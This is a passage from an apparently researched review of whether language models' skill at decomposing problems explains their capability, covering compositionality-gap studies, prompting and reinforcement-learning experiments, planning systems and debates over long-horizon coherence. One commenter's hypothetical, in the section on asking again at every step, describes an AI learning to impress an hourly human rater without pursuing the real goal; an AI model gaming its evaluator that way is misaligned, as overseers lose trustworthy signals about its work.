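Balesni and colleagues then tried to repair the failure. A transformer processes its layers in order, so it can't use Hay's name to look up her birthplace if the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the one where it finds the name. They trained the first fact of each set into Llama's lower layers and the second into the layers above, but this made no difference. They had not expected order to be the whole explanation, because facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, which should have given an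 accuracy of around 50%. Training the model to represent the intermediate name internally didn't help either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models carry out the steps in layer order at all.

Llama answered at better than chance under relaxed conditions, when both facts had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt along with ten unrelated sets. When the facts shared a document, the model may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing instead of composing the two facts. Putting facts about three other couples between the two facts lowered its accuracy, and putting in ten couples lowered it to chance.

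The most informative success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. After learning that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala, the model could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language at once, which required recalling from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 collections of such facts, it could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. If it could recall both facts for nearly all the questions it answered correctly, the gap was roughly 70%.

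Despite a gap of that size, a model with 8 billion parameters can combine two separately learned facts in one pass. Its failure with two invented facts therefore can't come simply from having too few layers, the kind of limit that the theoretical proofs concern. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model learns "Hay" in one form as an answer and in another as the subject of a question, and that the first form doesn't work well for looking up the next fact. They don't know why a real second fact makes the task possible. They also warn that facts added by a short extra round of training may not behave like those a model learns from years of human writing.

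### Newer models and other kinds of question

More recent models tend to be better at answering two-step questions without writing out the intermediate steps. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, which was better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

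These figures are accuracies, not gaps, but the questions use facts that models generally know. Gemini 3 Pro's gap on the two-step questions was 40% if it knew every fact, and smaller if it was missing some. Both companies have since released stronger models. In most practical uses, these models would also write out their reasoning, so a failure to answer immediately is weak evidence of what they can do when they reason first.

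Some models can't combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give the birth years of three people, three each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. Size alone can't be the reason, because the Llama model that Balesni's team tested is just as big and did better than chance with facts in its prompt. The two studies differ in how the models were trained and how the questions were worded.

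In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tested models on questions that each came with two documents, sometimes in different languages. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second says she became chief of protocol. The researchers removed any question the models could answer from one document alone. For each remaining question, they asked both the whole question and its two parts.

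They report that composition fails in up to 18% of cases. This is the share of wrongly answered questions for which the model, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, got both parts right, so it is not comparable with the gaps above. In the example of 100 questions, if the model got the 20 uncounted questions wrong, it made 52 errors and got both parts right in 32 of them. It would score 62% by this measure, although its gap is 40%. The 18% comes from questions and documents that were all in Chinese. When the languages were mixed, the highest figure was 11%, so the lower accuracy on mixed languages doesn't seem to come from more failures of composition.

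The reverse pattern was more common. For Chinese questions in mixed-language settings, 33% of the correct answers came with a wrong answer to the first part, as if the model had correctly answered that the actress became chief of protocol but misidentified her. The first document still contributed to the answer. When Meng and colleagues added more documents on similar topics, accuracy on these questions fell sharply, which suggests that the model was using the first document to find the right person without being able to name her. Some of the wrong first answers may only be different spellings, since Chinese has several ways to write a foreign name. The rest are further evidence that a model can solve a problem without being able to solve the parts a person would divide it into.

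The size of the gap also depends on how the parts fit together. In all of these examples, a model needs the answer to one part to ask the next. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) instead joined conditions with "and", as in asking whether a place is both on a river and near a border. Models did better on the joined questions than on the separate ones. This may be partly because one false condition makes the whole answer "no", so a model can get the joined question right while getting one of its parts wrong.

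### Knowing the plan and still failing

The wording of an ordinary two-step question shows what the steps are. Anyone who reads "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" can see that the first step is to find the author. A model that knows both facts and still answers wrongly has therefore failed to combine them. The size of its compositionality gap doesn't show whether it could find the steps in a problem that doesn't name them. A model with no gap on two-step questions might still never think of the import licence in the doctor's drug trial.

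Mathematical problems allow a better comparison of the two skills because the steps are not in the question. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) broke problems into milestones and tested whether models could reach each one separately. It also tested models on the original problem with a roadmap of the milestones, and then with the milestones' answers as well.

In 7% to 12% of cases, depending on the model, the model could reach every milestone but solved the problem only once it had the roadmap, so it had lacked the plan. In another 2% to 7%, it needed the answers as well. In the largest group for every model, 33% to 48% of cases, the model reached every milestone by itself but couldn't solve the problem even with the roadmap and the answers. The roadmaps were also similar to what the models wrote without help, which suggests that the models usually had a reasonable plan already.

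For these models and problems, composition was a much bigger obstacle than decomposition. The models had the parts and a plan, so their failures are better evidence against the sufficiency reading than the failures on two-step questions, which mostly come from models that had to answer without writing anything down. A defender of that reading could reply that the milestones may not cover the whole problem. If the hardest step lies between the last milestone and the final answer, a model can reach every milestone and still be missing a part.

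## Experiments that supply or train decomposition

Giving a model a plan for splitting a problem changes how it splits the problem but not its other abilities. Researchers have tested this kind of change since 2022, first by putting examples of good splits in the prompt and later by training models to split problems themselves. If general capability depends on decomposition, better splitting should improve performance on new problems, even if the model can solve only the same parts as before.

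### Writing the split into the prompt

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-stage method. One of its tasks is to join the last letter of each word in a list, so that "think, machine" gives "ke".

Suppose the list is "cold, store, clinic, nurse". In the first stage, the prompt includes an example of a list broken into pieces, and the model breaks the new list into growing pieces: "cold", then "cold, store", then "cold, store, clinic", then the whole list. In the second stage, a program gives the model these pieces in order, along with two solved examples. The model answers "d" for the first piece and "de" for the second. The program adds each answer to the prompt before giving the model the next piece. When the model reaches "cold, store, clinic", the prompt already contains the answer "de" for the first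 two words, so the model only has to add the "c" from "clinic". The last step adds the "e" from "nurse" and gives "dece".

Zhou and colleagues compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples state the last letter of each word but work through each list from scratch. Both prompts used example lists of two and three words. The model was code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and each row of the table covers 500 lists.

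| Words in the list | Examples without reasoning | Chain-of-thought prompting | Least-to-most prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 0% | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples raised its score on 12 words only to 38.4%.

The model split the lists perfectly and rarely got a last letter wrong. Most of its errors came from dropping or doubling a letter while joining, as when it added "w" to "dte" and got "dte". A 2.7% chance of error at each of 11 joins is enough to lower the score on 12 words to 74%. So even in a task this simple, a system can fail a quarter of the time despite splitting the problem correctly and knowing nearly all the parts.

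The method made a bigger difference on SCAN, the benchmark of simple commands. For the command "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", then translates them in that order. The prompts contained 8 examples of breaking up a command and 14 of translating one. On the test with longer action sequences, the model got 99.7% right. With chain-of-thought prompting it got 16.2%, although that prompt contained the same 14 translations.

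This is close to a direct test of the necessity reading, because the splitting changed while the model and its knowledge of the parts stayed the same. Without the splitting, the model failed most of the longer commands. But the researchers knew SCAN's grammar, which has only about 20 rules, and wrote the 14 translations to cover all of it. The experiment shows that the model could follow a splitting method that people had found. By Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalization, much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the prompt.

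### Questions that are harder to split

In SCAN, "walk twice" means the same thing in every command, so the model can translate it separately. This doesn't work for CFQ's questions about films, where "art director" may refer to the person who held that job on a particular film or to anyone who has ever held it. The two meanings need different database queries.

In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues therefore kept every subproblem a complete question. A series of prompts made the model find the clauses in a sentence, then the noun phrases and verb phrases inside them. A program used these to build a sequence of increasingly complex questions, which the model translated in order. For each question, the program also picked 4 to 35 solved examples whose structure matched the question's parts.

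Drozdov and colleagues' method averaged 95.0% on the three hardest CFQ splits, using examples drawn from only 1,000 questions. The previous best was 90.9%, from a specialised network trained on the full set of about 96,000.

Splitting contributed less here than on SCAN, and its effect is harder to isolate. On a sample of 500 questions, the same model scored 94.4% with the new method, 87.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 80.8% with solved examples alone. The two simpler methods used examples selected by shared words, so some of the gain may come from better examples. But the simpler methods also had the advantage of voting over 16 attempts at each question.

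Since these experiments, developers have trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer instead of giving it text to imitate. Models trained this way write long reasoning and commonly break a problem into steps without being shown how. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote separate programs for the maze, the combat and the patrols in ARC-AGI-3. Prompts that supply a ready-made split therefore matter less than they did, but the experiments leave open whether anyone can isolate and teach splitting as a skill.

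### One model to split and another to solve

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, used one model to break a question into parts and another to solve it. The first model wrote up to three subquestions without answering them. For "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?", it might ask for each man's age. The second model answered the subquestions and then the original question. The researchers tried GPT-3.5 and a weaker open model, Vicuna-13B, in both jobs. They also trained copies of Vicuna to imitate GPT-3.5's subquestions or its solutions.

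The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), DROP (questions about a passage of text) and Bamboogle (125 two-step questions). Scores are out of 100.

| Splits the question | Solves it | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
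| Nobody | Vicuna | 9.4 | 26.7 | 33.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | 28.5 | 20.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna trained to solve | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Replacing the solver lowered scores far more than replacing the splitter. On the mathematics problems, scores fell about 2 points when Vicuna did the splitting and 37 when it did the solving. Two systems that work from the same model's subquestions can therefore perform very differently, which counts against the identity reading. The result doesn't count against sufficiency, because Vicuna evidently lacked many of the solved parts.

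In mathematics, Vicuna's subquestions were often poor, yet they raised GPT-3.5's score from 20.3 to 62.9, almost as much as GPT-3.5's own subquestions did. Most of that gain probably came from writing out some intermediate steps, whether or not they were well chosen. The quality of the subquestions mattered more on DROP, where GPT-3.5 did hardly better with Vicuna's subquestions than with none. For a question about how many field goals two football teams kicked in the first half, Vicuna's subquestions were about which teams had played and who was ahead at the end, while GPT-3.5's were about each team's field goals.

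After training, Vicuna wrote subquestions about as useful as GPT-3.5's, but a copy trained to solve them remained well behind on mathematics and got worse on DROP. Wu and colleagues also report that skill at splitting problems carried over to other kinds of question, while skill at solving them did not. For instance, a copy trained to split only mathematics problems asked the right two questions about the field goals.

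These experiments suggest that skill at breaking problems into parts is easy to copy but hard to acquire, much as a student can learn in one lesson a theorem that took physicists years to find. If so, a small model that splits problems well may have got that skill from a large model that learned it from huge amounts of text. However, the questions in these tests were short, and their wording often revealed the parts.

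### Rewarding models for combining skills

Training by reward might give a model new skills or only make it use old ones more often. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that change strings of letters. Suppose a model has learned that *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its first letter, but has only seen the two functions separately. The test is whether it can work out *g*(*f*("cat")), which is "ttac" because *f* turns "cat" into "tac" and *g* then doubles the "t".

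Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on combined functions taught models to handle combinations they hadn't seen, including ones longer than those in training. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to imitate solutions to the same problems had neither effect. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found a similar contrast in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The model scored 36.9% in the zero-shot test, where memorised patterns help least, when it learned the separate skills first and then practised combining them for reward, compared with 10.5% when it only imitated solutions to the combined problems.

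Other experiments have had less success. In *OMEGA*, after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on each of two mathematical skills but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the model had first imitated some two-part examples, reinforcement learning taught it to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve each part.

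Differences in training explain some of the disagreement. OMEGA trained its models on each skill separately, whereas Yuan trained models on combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks. This does not explain the results of *Select and Improve*, whose models were trained on combinations. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right. A model that never completes a chain of three to five parts receives no reward to learn from, but it may complete a chain of two functions by luck often enough to start learning.

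The type of skill also matters. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters wrote programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, it solved 60% to 70% of problems with new combinations of features, such as gravity inside a moving box, up from almost none. The paper attributes the difference from *OMEGA* to how the parts fit together. A programmer can merge two pieces of a simulation without changing either much, while a mathematical problem may need a new idea to connect the methods. Even after training, the model solved close to 0% of problems that needed a different kind of solution.

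A model may also fail to notice that a task has parts. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that when the skills appear only as examples in a prompt, success depends on recognising that the task combines them and matching each skill to the right step. This is a small act of decomposition, which the experiments with strings of functions don't test because each problem specifies the functions and their order.

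In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and has to work out how to break the problem into parts. To make 60 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, the player can notice that 60 is 5 × 12 and then look for ways to make 5 and 12, which leads to (2 + 3) × (5 + 7). Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and tracked which trees a model mastered during reinforcement learning. The model learned to solve problems with more numbers than it had practised on, and to use tree shapes it had not seen.

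The model first learned to find balanced solutions like the one above. It kept having trouble with solutions such as 2 × (3 + (5 × 7)), in which the right-hand side of each operation contains the next one. These may be harder because writing them from left to right requires committing to "2 ×" before working out what follows. So the model learned to find splits it hadn't practised, but how well it did depended on their shape.

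### Whether a learned split carries over

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, came closer to training the splitter alone. Their harness, the Recursive Language Model, stores a long text outside the model's context. A first call to the model, the root, writes code that cuts the text into pieces, passes them to new calls and combines the answers. To count how many of 5,000 questions are about places, the root might write a loop that has other calls label 50 questions at a time, then add up the labels. The reinforcement learning used only what the root wrote, not the other calls' answers.

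The researchers trained the system on short texts and tested it on texts 2 to 64 times as long. Its performance on long texts rose roughly in step with its performance on short ones. The same model trained without a harness often did better on the short texts, but much less of its improvement carried over to the long ones. A trajectory that works for 50 questions also works for 5,000 if the root only has to change how many times the loop runs.

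Being able to split a task wasn't enough for a model to handle long texts. A model using another harness, Pi, could also call sub-agents, but it learned habits such as having them read fixed portions of the text or writing out long lists by hand. These habits worked on short texts but failed on long ones.

The split also carried over to new subjects. After learning to find documents with a similar writing style, the system was better at finding similar mathematics problems. After learning to sort tweets by the opinion they express, it was better at finding errors in transcripts of language models. These results bear on whether decomposition is one skill or many, but Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of tasks that can be solved with the same strategy. The experiment therefore shows that a strategy can transfer between subjects, not that the system could devise a new one for a task with a different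 structure.

In a later experiment, they trained the root on easier, artificial tasks in which the other calls could be fake. Across eight difficult benchmarks, the trained model did 26.9% better on average than the same model without that training in the same harness, and it used about half as many tokens. A system can therefore learn a good deal about dividing up work without a real solver for the parts.

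### Planning in levels

Planning researchers had separated these jobs long before language models. Hierarchical task network planning dates from the 1970s. The planner starts with a large task and a library of methods, each a recipe for replacing one task with several smaller ones under certain conditions. The task "get the drug into the country" might have two methods. The first is to buy through a local distributor, and it applies if one already holds a licence. The second applies otherwise, and it is to apply for a licence, hire a customs agent and find a cold store. The planner keeps replacing tasks until only actions are left, and it goes back to try another method when one fails. Methods can leave the order of their steps open, which helps with conflicts like the Sussman anomaly.

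People usually write the methods, so they supply most of the knowledge about how to split tasks. The planner only has to find a set of methods that work together.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of decomposition, the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999. An option consists of a way of behaving, the situations in which it can start and a rule for when it stops. For example, the option "drive to the airport" can start wherever there is a car and stops at the terminal. An agent that chooses among options can plan a journey as five choices instead of thousands of steering movements.

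Options normally run one at a time, and *Learning to Compose Skills* (2017) argues that this is often the wrong way to combine skills. In Pac-Man, the player has to collect food and avoid ghosts. An agent that switches between the two will walk into a ghost while collecting food. In the paper's experiments, agents instead learn to blend skills into a single behavior that serves both goals, and this was more efficient than learning to put the skills in order.

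A language model can write its own methods as it goes, but it still has to decide when to split a task. In ADaPT, a 2023 system by Archiki Prasad and colleagues, the model first attempts the whole task. If it fails, a planner divides the task into steps, and the system repeats the process for each step. The system doesn't have to predict which subproblems the model can already solve, because the model tries each one first. This works best where a failed attempt wastes little and is easy to detect. The doctor, for example, can't use trial and error to find out whether she needs an import licence, because customs could seize the drug.

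*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolates subtasks from each other. A supervisor draws a graph showing which subtasks need results from others. The searches for flights and attractions, for instance, can run separately. While the model works on one subtask, it sees only the results that subtask needs, so problems in the flight search can't affect the choice of museums. If something goes wrong in a subtask, the model replans only that subtask.

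The usual point of comparison is ReAct, which decides on one action at a time with the whole history in view. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, isolating the subtasks gave these results:

| Test | ReAct | Isolated subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions answered correctly | 72% | 73% |
| ScienceWorld, average reward in simulated experiments | 58.3 | 56.2 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints satisfied | 15% | 32.5% |
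| TravelPlanner, trips that satisfy every constraint | 0% | 0.8% |

With GPT-4o, the method did better than ReAct on ScienceWorld but worse on HotpotQA, and in travel planning neither produced a trip that met every constraint. The method's clearest benefit was that it used up to 82% fewer tokens than earlier planning methods. Travel planning may be poorly suited to isolated subtasks because some constraints apply to the whole trip. A hotel, a flight and a restaurant can each be a sensible choice but together exceed the budget. Dividing the task more cleanly doesn't fix this, because the problem arises when the choices are combined.

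A newer experiment compares splitting a task with checking the result. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM-5.2 a set of 104 everyday requests, such as researching a topic and turning the findings into a report. With neither stage, their system scored 0.771 out of 1. Adding only a stage that split the request into subtasks raised the score to 0.804, as did adding only a stage that checked and repaired the final product. With both, the score was 0.821, but the average time per request rose from 28 minutes to 54. On 12 of the requests, the version with neither stage beat the version with both.

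GLM-5.2 could already split a request in its own reasoning, so the ablation measures only what an explicit list of subtasks adds. The small gain therefore doesn't mean that decomposition contributes little to such tasks.

### Splitting too finely

In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one agent tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, with workflows that divided each task into 1 to 10 subgoals. The pass rate rose up to six subgoals and then fell. Chen and colleagues cite this result in *The Horizon Gap*, noting that harnesses that decompose tasks more aggressively are not always better.

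A simulation shows how this can happen. An agent has to reach a total of 100 by adding numbers whose size it controls only roughly. The harness divides the 100 into equal stages, and a stage counts as finished when the agent lands within 2 of its target. With a single stage, the agent may run out of moves before reaching 100. With 50 stages, each target is 2, and an agent that normally moves about 10 at a time will overshoot. Small errors also add up. If each stage is off by 2, the total can be off by 8 after four stages and by 40 after 20, even though the agent has passed every stage.

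The best number of stages was therefore lower for agents that move in larger steps. Vicuna's results on DROP may be a real case of the same kind. It scored 26.7 when it answered directly and 20.9 when it first divided the question, perhaps because each subquestion gave it another chance to make a mistake. Constant replanning can also waste tokens. Chen and colleagues describe a study of agents that call data tools, in which writing a full plan and revising it only when necessary was as accurate as planning one step at a time and used a half to a third of the tokens.

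Wang and colleagues also tried giving the agent only the beginning of a plan. One task, scheduling requests to a language model, had a ten-step workflow. When the agent received all ten steps, it got stuck revising its intermediate decisions and never finished. When the same agent received only the first three, which were to read the inputs, find feasible sizes and choose shared shapes, it planned the rest itself and completed the task. This result comes from one task and one agent, but in the team's simulations, stronger agents also did best with fewer prescribed stages.

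These findings make it harder to measure decomposition skill by grading plans. Whether a subproblem counts as solved depends on the system that will attempt it, so a plan that suits one model can be too coarse for a weaker one and too fine for a stronger one. Part of the skill is knowing what the solver can do. To compare two planners, a tester has to run their plans with the same solver, then repeat the comparison with other solvers, because the ranking may change.

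## Arguments over whether decomposition skill brings long-horizon coherence

An agent that works through subgoals has to remember what each one is for, notice when one fails, and return to the main goal afterwards. An agent that does this well seems likely to stay on course over a long task. But decomposition also turns one long task into many short ones, so perhaps no part of the system has to stay on course for long. People who agree that decomposition matters can therefore disagree about whether it brings long-horizon coherence or makes it unnecessary.

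### Remembering what a subgoal is for

After achieving a subgoal, the General Problem Solver returned to the previous goal. This is easy for a computer as long as the goals stay the same. A doctor organising a drug trial abroad has a harder job because her circumstances change. She has hired a customs agent to get the drug into the country. If a local factory starts making the drug, she can let him go, but she will realise this only if she remembers why she hired him. An assistant who knew only that the trial needs a customs agent would keep paying him.

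Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more general argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Long tasks take place in a large world that the agent can't fully observe, where unexpected obstacles keep disrupting its plans. An agent that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so an agent that succeeds probably gets past each obstacle and returns to the same target.

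Soares calls this behaviour "wanting", and says he isn't making a claim about the agent's inner life. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares describes the link between long tasks and wanting as almost a tautology, and on his definitions it nearly is. But his argument involves decomposition only as part of making and revising long-term plans. He infers steady pursuit of a target from success at long tasks, and doesn't claim that skill at splitting problems produces either of them. An agent that split every problem well and then forgot about the pieces wouldn't be a counterexample, because it wouldn't succeed at long tasks.

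In an earlier comment about planning experiments, Soares argued that a complete plan has to specify what to do after every possible result. If each of ten experiments can turn out in three ways, there are 59,049 possible sequences of results, and the planner would have to think through all of them although only one will happen. Waiting for each result and then thinking takes much less work. On this view, an agent can't finish splitting up a long task before starting it, and has to keep splitting it as results come in, with the same goal in mind each time.

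This is the best argument for a connection, but it shows that good decomposition requires coherence over a long task, not that decomposition produces it. Shallice and Burgess's patients did well on intelligence tests but lost track of simple errands, which suggests that a person can be good at decomposition without staying coherent over a long task.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks. In its preliminary data, scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. That fits Soares's emphasis on obstacles, but stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the higher SWE-bench scores.

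### Asking again at every step

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a system might achieve long-term results without any lasting aim of its own. A system that is good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" may be just as good at answering the same question about Y. If a person asks about X every morning and describes what has happened since the day before, they will get a series of actions that lead around obstacles towards X, even though the system only answers one question at a time.

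Soares had cited a series of novels with heavy foreshadowing as an example of a long task that AI did badly. Christiano pointed out that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and then write the earlier scenes with the note at hand. Decomposition does replace a kind of coherence here, since whoever writes chapter three can work from the note without remembering the whole plot. But someone still has to update the note if chapter twelve turns out differently.

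Another commenter imagined a six-month project in which a person rates the AI's actions after each hour by how promising they look for the final result. The AI might learn to do whatever impresses the rater within the hour and never develop a goal that lasts six months.

Another commenter accepted Soares's argument for planning tasks, where the world interferes, but doubted it for design tasks such as designing a rocket. A large enough model might produce the whole design in one go, the way language models already answer many questions. Engineers would then build a prototype, see what their specification had left out, and ask the model again with a better specification. The commenter also mentioned the reply that good engineers try an idea, watch it fail and try another. Designing would then involve the same struggle with obstacles as any other long task, but on paper or in the designer's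 head.

In each of these examples, something outside the model keeps track of the goal, whether the person asking, the note, the rater or the engineers. The examples show that a model can contribute to a long task without staying coherent for long, but not that the task can be done without anything keeping it coherent.

Christiano also objected that language-model agents already adapt to obstacles when someone prompts them to achieve X, but a new prompt can give them a new goal. The usual arguments about AI risk, he said, depend on wants that people can't control. That distinction matters a great deal for risk but much less for coherence, because an agent that keeps its actions consistent with the goal in its prompt for a month is coherent over that month, even if its user could redirect it at any time.

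### Bounded services and short-term goals

Drexler (2019) gives the most developed version of this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could become general without any single system being general. Many services would each perform a limited task, and for some that task would be developing new services. GreaterWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time, as opposed to an agent with open-ended goals.

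Drexler's model is the division of labour in a company. A chemical firm needs organic chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, who can train and work separately because their fields overlap so little. The manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of what each one knows. Drexler would divide medical research in the same way, with different AI systems to develop techniques, run experiments, model the biology and manage projects. People would oversee the systems and choose the strategy. He argues that an AI able to make excellent strategic decisions could offer people excellent options instead, and that they would usually have time to choose because long-term strategy rarely depends on a fast response. About four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, he thought that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed very differently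 from anything he had anticipated.

If Drexler is right, a collection of AI systems could be general and good at dividing up work even if none of them pursued a goal for long. But the longest tasks he describes are managing projects and choosing strategy. He leaves strategy to people, who already have long-horizon coherence, and his reasons for expecting them to keep that role have more to do with trust and authority than with what AI could do.

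Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world* (2022), distinguish short-term from long-term goals by how early people can judge the work, not by how many steps it takes. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because other engineers can judge the design before anyone builds it. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. They expect AI to have a large advantage over people at short-term goals and a small one, if any, at long-term goals, which would make AI much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

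One reason they give is that the world is chaotic. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones for a few days, and then the advantage disappears. They see a similar pattern in Swedish army test scores. The men who went on to run large companies averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while future doctors averaged 1.2 but earned a third as much. The scores are weak evidence because they show who gets these jobs, not how much better a more intelligent person would do them.

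Barak and Edelman also argue that training on short objectives doesn't naturally produce long-term goals. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict one token at a time. To maximize its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" repeatedly, losing points on the first few but gaining on the rest, because after ten of them the next "blah" is easy to predict. GPT-3 doesn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately. The example applies less well to newer models, which developers also reward for reaching a correct answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

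A reader objected that engineers and scientists also need long-term plans. Richard Hamilton worked out how one might prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, well before anyone could tell whether the approach would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Good software engineers likewise make early choices about structure that help much later. Under Barak and Edelman's definition, the finished proof is a short-term product because mathematicians can check it, but Hamilton's decision to pursue the approach was long-term. So even work that ends in a checkable product can include long stretches when nobody can check whether it is going well.

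### Coherence of the parts and of the whole

Supporters of Soares can grant most of this and answer that the assembled system still pursues the outcome. One commenter argued that the language model alone may not pursue a distant goal, but that a larger system does if it combines the model with a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step towards that goal.

Coherence can therefore describe either a component or a whole system. A component is coherent over a task if it keeps its own actions consistent with the goal from beginning to end. A system is coherent if its combined actions stay consistent with the goal, however briefly each component works on it. In Christiano's examples, the system is coherent even though each component works only briefly. Soares's argument is most plausible as a claim about systems.

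Drexler resists treating a set of services as a single agent. Services can compete with or criticise one another, and a client can consult one without the others, which isn't possible with a single agent. But he concedes that people could combine services into a system that behaves like a single agent. Commenters on Soares's post discussed the same issue using the example of companies. One said that companies achieve long-term goals without employees who want those goals. Another replied that the employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses, and so on up the hierarchy.

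A system can have a property that no single component is responsible for. Saltzer (1996) gives the example of internet names in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, his notes for a computer science course at MIT. Every computer needs a different name, and there were about 450 million computers when he last revised the notes. No central office could assign so many names. Instead, one person created "edu" and let someone else assign names within it. That person created "mit" and left the next level to MIT's network staff, and so on down to the person who named one machine "ginger". Each person only had to avoid repeating a name on a short list, and this was enough to make every full name unique.

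A long task can work like this only if parts that are each correct must add up to a correct whole. That holds for names, but the drug trial can drift from its purpose through admissions that are each defensible.

### One error in a hundred steps

Arithmetic can test claims made by both sides. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000.

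The same calculation gives the longest task a system can manage. If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, and errors are independent, the chance of getting *H* steps right in a row is *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* ln *p* = ln *s*, so

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

At 99% accuracy per step, a system has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. At 99.9%, it has a 50% chance of completing 693. When errors are rare, the horizon *H* is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A system that makes fewer errors per step can therefore complete much longer tasks without getting any better at keeping track of its goal. Whether accuracy falls as a task goes on has to be measured. If it does, the horizon will be shorter than the formula predicts.

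Barak and Edelman apply similar reasoning to training. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward at the end shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With the figures above, a system in training would reach the reward about once in 23,000 attempts.

If the system divides the task into 100 blocks of ten steps, its chance of getting a block right is 0.99^10, about 90.4%, and its chance of getting all 100 right is still 4 in 100,000. Splitting the task doesn't help by itself, because the steps are the same and each has the same chance of error. But if the system checks each block and redoes it until it is right, a block takes 1.106 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 1,106 steps and always succeeds.

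The table shows the effect of checking separately from the effect of keeping finished work. It is based on the assumptions that checks are perfect and use no resources, and that the system repeats work until it succeeds.

| When the system checks | What it keeps when it finds an error | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | Nothing | 23.2 million |
| After every step | Nothing | 2.3 million |
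| After every ten steps | All earlier blocks | 1,106 |
| After every step | All earlier steps | 1,010 |

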